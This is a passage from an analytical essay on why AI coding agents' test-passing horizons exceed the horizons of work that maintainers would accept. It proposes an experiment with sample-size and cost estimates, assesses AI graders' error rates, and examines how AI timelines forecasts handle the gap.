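| Defect half-life | Lengths compared | q at each length | Solutions per length, all clean work accepted | Solutions per length, 68% accepted |
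|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15 minutes and 1 hour | 0.96 and 0.84 | 104 | 591 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour and 8 hours | 0.84 and 0.25 | 10 | 22 |
| 40 hours | 1 hour and 16 hours | 0.98 and 0.76 | 34 | 161 |
| 40 hours | 1 hour and 40 hours | 0.98 and 0.50 | 12 | 36 |
| 400 hours | 1 hour and 40 hours | 1.00 and 0.93 | 122 | about 1,800 |

The formula slightly underestimates the required sample size when samples are very small. An exact test would need about 13 and 27 solutions in the second row instead of 10 and 22.

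Inconsistent reviewers raise the required sample size almost sixfold in the first row, which is a strong practical reason to agree on the requirements in advance. Using longer tasks helps even more. METR's maintainers reviewed 265 passing AI patches, but most were for short tasks, where this design would struggle to detect even a four-hour half-life.

The reviews won't be independent, because solutions to the same project tend to share its difficulties. If each project contributes *m* solutions and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the required number of solutions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four solutions per project and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 120 solutions provide about as much information as 63 independent ones. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, which here means whole projects.

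The human baseline also adds uncertainty. A reasonable main study would have 30 projects, each with four passing AI solutions and two human ones at every task length. With a correlation of 0.3, the comparison between one hour and 40 hours would have about 80% power to detect a 40-hour half-life after correcting for the human baseline. Reviewing the same projects at both lengths should increase the power somewhat.

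A flat result could rule out fast accumulation but couldn't prove that the discount is fixed. Even if the corrected acceptance rate were exactly equal at one hour and 40 hours, the 95% interval would still allow any half-life longer than about 73 hours.

### The cost in reviewer hours

Suppose, as in the earlier review example, that a maintainer needs ten minutes of reading for every hour a solution took to write, and at least 15 minutes per solution.

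| Human time | Reading time per solution | Reading time for 120 AI and 60 human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 hours |
| 4 hours | 40 minutes | 120 hours |
| 16 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 480 hours |
| 40 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1,200 hours |

That is 1,845 hours for one AI. Each further AI adds 1,230, because reviewers read the human solutions only once, so three generations take about 4,300 hours. A second reviewer for a quarter of the solutions brings the total to 5,400. Repairing ten rejected solutions per length for each AI adds roughly 190 hours if each serious defect takes half an hour to fix, which makes about 5,600 hours in all. That is almost three working years and would cost $560,000 at $100 an hour. Writing the second human version of all 30 projects takes another 1,200 hours. Steps 4 and 5 need little extra reading, since tests can grade most of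 that work.

This study is large but feasible, given that METR collected 2,529 hours of timed human attempts for its first task suite. The AI runs would probably cost much less than the reviewers. Deng and colleagues put the cost of a full run of their 98 milestones at about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5.

The 40-hour solutions take up two thirds of the reading time, but dropping them would increase the total reading needed. If the reviews are independent, detecting a 40-hour half-life from AI solutions alone takes about 250 hours of reading when comparing one-hour tasks with 40-hour tasks. Comparing one-hour tasks with 16-hour tasks takes about 470 hours because it requires many more solutions.

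A pilot could be far smaller. It could use ten projects, each with a one-hour task and a 16-hour task, and collect three AI solutions and two human ones for each task. Reviewers would need about 150 hours to read them. The AI's acceptance rates alone would then be enough to detect a half-life of up to about eight hours. If the rates fell that steeply, the main study could use shorter tasks.

### What could go wrong, and how it would show

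**The long projects that pass the tests are mostly the easier ones.** Suppose half of the projects are easy for the AI, with a defect half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of four. On the 16-hour versions, reviewers would accept 50% of passing solutions to the easy projects and 6% of those to the hard ones, an average of 28%. But if the AI passes 90% of the easy projects and 10% of the hard ones, 90% of the solutions that reach a reviewer come from easy projects. Measured acceptance is then 46%, which makes defects seem to build up more slowly than they actually do.

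If the projects that pass at 16 hours also had higher acceptance in their one-hour versions, the long sample is unusually easy. Repeating each project until it has enough passing solutions, then weighting all projects equally, corrects for this. With a 10% pass rate, four passing solutions take about 40 attempts. Some projects will never pass. Dropping them only at the long lengths would bias the slope, and Zhao shows that even dropping them at every length can distort an estimate, so the results should appear both with and without them. Accepted success, R(t), avoids the problem because it counts every attempt.

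Selection also affects comparisons between generations of AI. A newer AI passes harder projects than an older one, so its average acceptance may fall even if its code has improved on every project. Comparing the two only on projects that both pass would show whether this has happened.

Reviewers get tired, and after six hours of reviewing a 40-hour change, a maintainer may start to skim. That would raise q on the long tasks, which matter most. The experimenters can check for this by planting known defects in extra copies of the human solutions. These copies must stay out of the human baseline. If reviewers find 90% of the defects in one-hour changes but 50% in 40-hour changes, their acceptance rates at the two lengths aren't comparable. Limiting review sessions to two hours and randomizing their order should help.

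**Stricter tests catch defects that the original tests miss.** *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a strengthened set of tests for SWE-bench Verified that rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests. Suppose 60% of solutions pass and reviewers accept half of those, so accepted success (R) is 30%. If stricter tests remove a fifth of the passing solutions, all of which reviewers would have rejected, the pass rate (S) falls to 48% and the share of passing solutions that reviewers accept (q) rises to 62.5%, while R stays at 30%.

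If the long versions have more thorough tests, q can look flat while defects build up just as fast. In that case, S and q move in opposite directions while R stays the same. Running the tests on the planted defects shows how strict the tests are at each length. A second, stronger suite for every project would show how much the result depends on the choice of tests.

### AI graders in place of maintainers

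AI graders could greatly reduce the cost. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework, at three levels of effort. The most expensive model's 270 reviews cost $23.30, or about nine cents each. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong.

Across all the models and effort levels, the graders accepted 59% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. More effort helped, but even at the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behavior that the failing test checks. However, the graders were prompted not to reject a patch over style or complexity, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch the quality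 problems that led many of METR's maintainers to reject passing code.

A grader with constant error rates would flatten the curve. Let *m* be the share of bad solutions it accepts and *f* the share of good ones it rejects. Its overall acceptance rate is then

a = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m

With m = 0.59 and f = 0.09, a true fall in q from 84% at one hour to 25% at eight would look like a fall from 86% to 67%. If the error rates are known, the experimenters can recover the true value:

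q = (a − m) / (1 − f − m)

The problem is worse if the grader's error rates change with task length. If the same grader accepted 90% of bad eight-hour solutions, its acceptance rate would rise from 86% to 90% while true acceptance fell from 84% to 25%. Shen and colleagues reviewed only patches for single issues, so we can't assume the error rates they found apply to a 40-hour project.

Graders may also share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an outside specification, a reviewer from the same model family can only check the code against itself. Two graders that each miss 40% of defects will together miss 16% if their errors are independent, but still 40% if they miss the same defects.

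*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this overlap with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. When the same model did two reviews, both reviews found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% when two different models did them. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. The same-model records also lack raw output, so that part of the comparison is less secure.

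Different models don't make fully independent errors either. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors. That would be a particular problem in step 7, because if newer agents and newer graders make more of the same errors, the gap between tests and review could appear to close from one generation to the next.

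Written requirements make AI graders more useful. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 115 patches against lists of requirements that an AI had drafted and people had corrected. On the 70% of patches where three human raters agreed from the start, it recognized 94% of the valid patches, and 80% of those it called valid were valid. On the full set, only 65% of those it called valid were valid, so it was least reliable where the raters had disagreed at first. People had to edit 44 of the 50 drafts. The patches also fixed individual bugs, which are much easier to specify than a week of work.

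The best use of AI graders is therefore to read every solution while maintainers read a random sample at each length, including solutions the graders accepted. The maintainers' verdicts give *m* and *f* separately for each length and each generation of AI. With error rates like those Shen and colleagues found, the correction divides by about 0.33, which triples the sampling error, so the same precision requires about nine times as many solutions. Having the AI graders read them costs almost nothing, but producing that many passing 40-hour solutions would be expensive, and the maintainers would still have to read enough of them to measure how often the graders are wrong.

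## Carrying the answer into forecasts

Nobody has run such an experiment, so anyone who forecasts from test horizons has to make an assumption about whether the gap grows with task length. A constant gap delays every milestone by the same amount, while a growing gap delays later milestones more than earlier ones and can prevent some from being reached at all.

### How long the gap delays a milestone

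If the review horizon is *k* times shorter than the test horizon and both double every *d* months, the review horizon reaches any given length *d* × log₂(*k*) months after the test horizon does. METR's maintainer review found a sevenfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 2.8 doublings. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, the delay is 10 months for tasks of any length.

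If the review horizon takes *D* months to double instead of *d*, a milestone *m* times as long as today's test horizon is late by

D × log₂(k) + (D − d) × log₂(m)

The second term grows with the length of the milestone. The table starts from a 40-hour test horizon, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a sevenfold gap, and shows how many months each horizon takes to reach the milestone.

| Milestone | Test horizon | Review horizon, gap stays sevenfold | Review horizon, doubles half as fast | Review horizon, defect rate never falls |
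|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week's work (40 hours) | 0 | 10.1 | 20.2 | Never |
| A month's work (167 hours) | 7.4 | 17.5 | 35.1 | Never |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 20.3 | 30.4 | 60.8 | Never |

These figures are arithmetic rather than predictions, because the sevenfold gap comes from a 2025 model and mostly short tasks. Nobody has measured the gap on 40-hour tasks.

The last column follows from the ceiling in the accumulation model. With β = 1 and no fixed discount, a sevenfold gap at a 40-hour test horizon implies a defect half-life of about 7.1 hours. The review horizon is now 5.7 hours, and unlimited progress on the tests alone would raise it only to 7.1 hours. If the half-life instead doubled every 7.2 months, the review horizon would reach a month's work in about 33 months.

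### Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons

METR's forecast assumed that real-world performance falls short of benchmark performance by a fixed factor. Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend pointed to AIs that, in under a decade, would independently do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. A tenfold error would shift the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the growth rate they measured and 12 months at the current rate.

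*Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025), from Epoch AI, asked why AIs with one-hour horizons hadn't automated more of the short tasks people do at work. It gave three reasons: horizons vary between domains, real work often needs far more than 50% reliability, and real tasks depend on context that the AI lacks. For example, an AI can write a good email about a job but may not know whether the sender wants the job. The article put more weight on METR's doubling time than on the level of the horizon, so its view is closest to a fixed discount, though it doesn't estimate one.

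Reliability alone could account for a large discount. By the article's rough extrapolation, requiring 99% success shortens a horizon about 100-fold, equivalent to two years of growth at the current pace. The article doesn't establish how dependence on context changes with task length. If longer tasks depend more on context, the discount varies with task length.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has handled the gap in several ways. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods to predict when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extended METR's trend. The other predicted when AIs would reach the top of the RE-Bench benchmark, then explicitly allowed for the gap by adding time for AIs to progress from there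 to real-world tasks.

The group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), made the allowance less visible. It extrapolates METR's trend to the horizon that an AI would supposedly need to replace a company's whole coding staff. The forecasters have to guess that horizon, and multiplying it by seven has the same effect on the forecast date as a fixed sevenfold gap. In the comments, a critic called a requirement of 3 or 125 years "complete overkill", and one of the forecasters agreed about the 125-year figure. Another commenter defended an inflated figure as a way to allow for tacit knowledge.

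In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required task length at 80% success from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. An impression of one model is weak evidence for such a change, because a gap that grows with task length would be hard to notice in everyday use.

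The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, since an AI that beats people at every length would have an infinite horizon. A fixed gap then matters less. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a sevenfold gap delays month-long tasks by 7 months and year-long tasks by only 5. But if the defect rate were constant, the ceiling would stay the same however fast the test horizon grew. The model can't represent this case because it has no separate growth rate for accepted work.

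### Forecasts that have dropped time horizons

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at leading companies. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and project when uplift will reach the level that full automation would imply.

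Uplift should already reflect much of the gap, so this method doesn't assume a fixed discount or a slower trend. An engineer who spends the morning repairing AI code, for example, gets less of a speedup that day. But uplift estimates rely on employees' self-reports, and a defect that causes trouble a year later won't affect what they report this month.

The latest forecast moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The methods they list extrapolate research judgment, uplift and the share of research tasks that AI has automated, but not METR's time horizon.

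Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Faster progress at a real company is better evidence than a benchmark score, because any gap between benchmark and real-world success today has already reduced that progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue as companies give AIs longer pieces of work. If the defect rate were constant, the acceleration would level off.

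Thomas Kwa took a similar approach in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa left out time horizons because the AI Futures model was too sensitive to them. Changing one assumption about how horizons grow could move that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters instead of 33 and directly estimates the share of AI research work that AI can automate. It starts from a share of 25% to 50% in January 2026, and the median simulation reaches 99% in 2032.

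The starting share is meant to describe real work, so it already includes any fixed discount. A widening gap would instead affect the gain in software efficiency needed to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for this gain is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, and values above about 37-fold move the 99% date into 2036. The note also suggests that a correction factor between real and benchmark horizons could help estimate the gain. So the model assumes neither a fixed discount nor a slower trend, though someone who believed in either could add it.

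### Critics and defenders of the trend

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects both the level and the slope of METR's trend. Some readers had said that flaws in the human timings affect every task equally and so leave the doubling time intact. Witkin replies in Section 3 that METR's sample has too few specialists, who might finish the long tasks much faster while taking about as long on the short ones. The true growth curve would then be shallower. Public solutions also exist for some tasks but not others, which inflates AI success unevenly. These objections support a slower trend, but they concern how METR measured human time and which tasks it used, not hidden defects.

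Correcting for even a large bias of this kind would slow the trend only moderately. Suppose specialists are no faster than METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but 18 times as fast on 40-hour tasks. There would then be 7.1 doublings between those lengths instead of 11.2, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 5.7 months. The actual bias is probably smaller, because specialists seem to be faster on short tasks too. The largest speed differences METR found were on small repository issues, one of which took a maintainer only five minutes.

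Naam also uses the company records described earlier to argue for a slower trend. At 80% success, the original AI 2027 scenario implied task lengths 111 times those recorded inside OpenAI and 114 times those recorded inside Google. The evidence that this gap is widening covers only a few months, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* takes roughly the opposite view. It estimates that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are a third to a half of METR's figures, and suggests that the gap isn't growing rapidly. A fixed gap of that size would push forecast dates back by only four to six months. The article distinguishes software that an AI can build through many small improvements from software that requires a good understanding of the whole, such as distributed systems. If the second kind makes up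 a larger share of the longest projects, a gap that is steady on average today could still widen.

### Code that only AI maintains

Some people reply that maintainers' standards will stop mattering. Maintainers ask for short functions and clear documentation because people have to read the code. If AIs write, review and maintain a program, people may not need to read it. Some evidence on agents supports this, since neither Trivedi and Schmitt nor Chapados and colleagues found that tidier code clearly raised pass rates.

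If this reply is right, the gap could shrink a lot. Suppose reviewers accept 57% of passing solutions and half of the rejections concern only readability. Ignoring those rejections would raise acceptance to about 79%. With β = 1, the gap would fall from sevenfold to less than twofold, and the delay from 10 months to 3.

The remaining rejections matter whether people or AIs maintain the code. A patch that fails to fix the problem or breaks something else harms users even if no person ever opens the file. Such faults also cause problems for AI maintainers, as happened in the experiments by Patel and colleagues and in Carlini's compiler.

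These may also be the defects that build up, since each new feature can depend on a wrong assumption made earlier. With a fixed discount of 0.75, a defect half-life of four hours and a 40-hour test horizon, the review horizon is about two hours. If nobody cares about the faults behind the fixed discount, such as missing documentation, the review horizon rises to three and a half hours, but the defect half-life still keeps it from passing four.

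So code that only AIs maintain would still generally need to be judged, but by a different standard. A human maintainer's taste becomes irrelevant, and the useful test is whether the next change succeeds without taking more work than it would on well-written code. People will still need to understand some programs, such as those whose safety someone is legally responsible for.

### Making a forecast today

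A forecaster should state both horizons. In December 2026, leading AIs have a test horizon of about 40 hours, but nobody has measured their review horizon. The sevenfold gap from 2025 would put it at about 6 hours, while Redwood Research's estimate for internal tasks would suggest 13 to 20 hours. Which horizon to use depends on the milestone. The test horizon is enough for forecasting when AIs could make a program run faster, if a trustworthy test can check both its speed and its output. Forecasting when AIs could replace a company's engineers requires something much closer to the review horizon.

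A forecaster can then put a probability on each model. Suppose, for illustration, that a fixed sevenfold gap gets 55%, a review horizon that doubles half as fast as the test horizon gets 30%, and a constant defect rate gets 15%. Using the dates in the first table, the chance that the review horizon reaches a month's work is 55% within two years and 85% within three. It never rises above 85%, because the review horizon never reaches a month under a constant defect rate. For the same reason, an average date would be meaningless. The median is 17.5 months, but moving ten percentage points from the first model to the second shifts it to 35.

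A forecaster who has already applied a sevenfold discount needs a more specific reason than general caution to also favor the models with slower growth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

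Finally, the forecast should include an observation that would change it. The best one would be the share of passing solutions that reviewers accept on the same 16-hour tasks, measured for today's AIs and again when AIs' test horizon is four times as long, which should be in about seven months. The table gives the predictions, assuming a sevenfold gap today, β = 1, and reviewers who accept all defect-free work.

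| Model | Accepted today | Accepted after seven months | Months until the review horizon reaches a month's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount | 57% | 57% | 17.5 |
| Accumulation, half-life doubles as fast as the test horizon | 21% | 68% | 17.5 |
| Accumulation, half-life doubles half as fast | 21% | 46% | 33 |
| Accumulation, half-life never rises | 21% | 21% | Never |

The first result helps show whether defects build up as tasks get longer, and the change over seven months helps set the forecast date. Real results will probably fall between these rows. Even after the baseline correction, METR's maintainers accepted only about 58% of passing solutions to mostly short tasks, a rate too low for the buildup of defects alone to explain.

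Until someone collects these data, records of accepted work can give a rougher indication. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long merged pull requests to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. If the share of such days stopped rising while test horizons kept doubling, a forecaster should move some probability from the fixed discount to the slower models.
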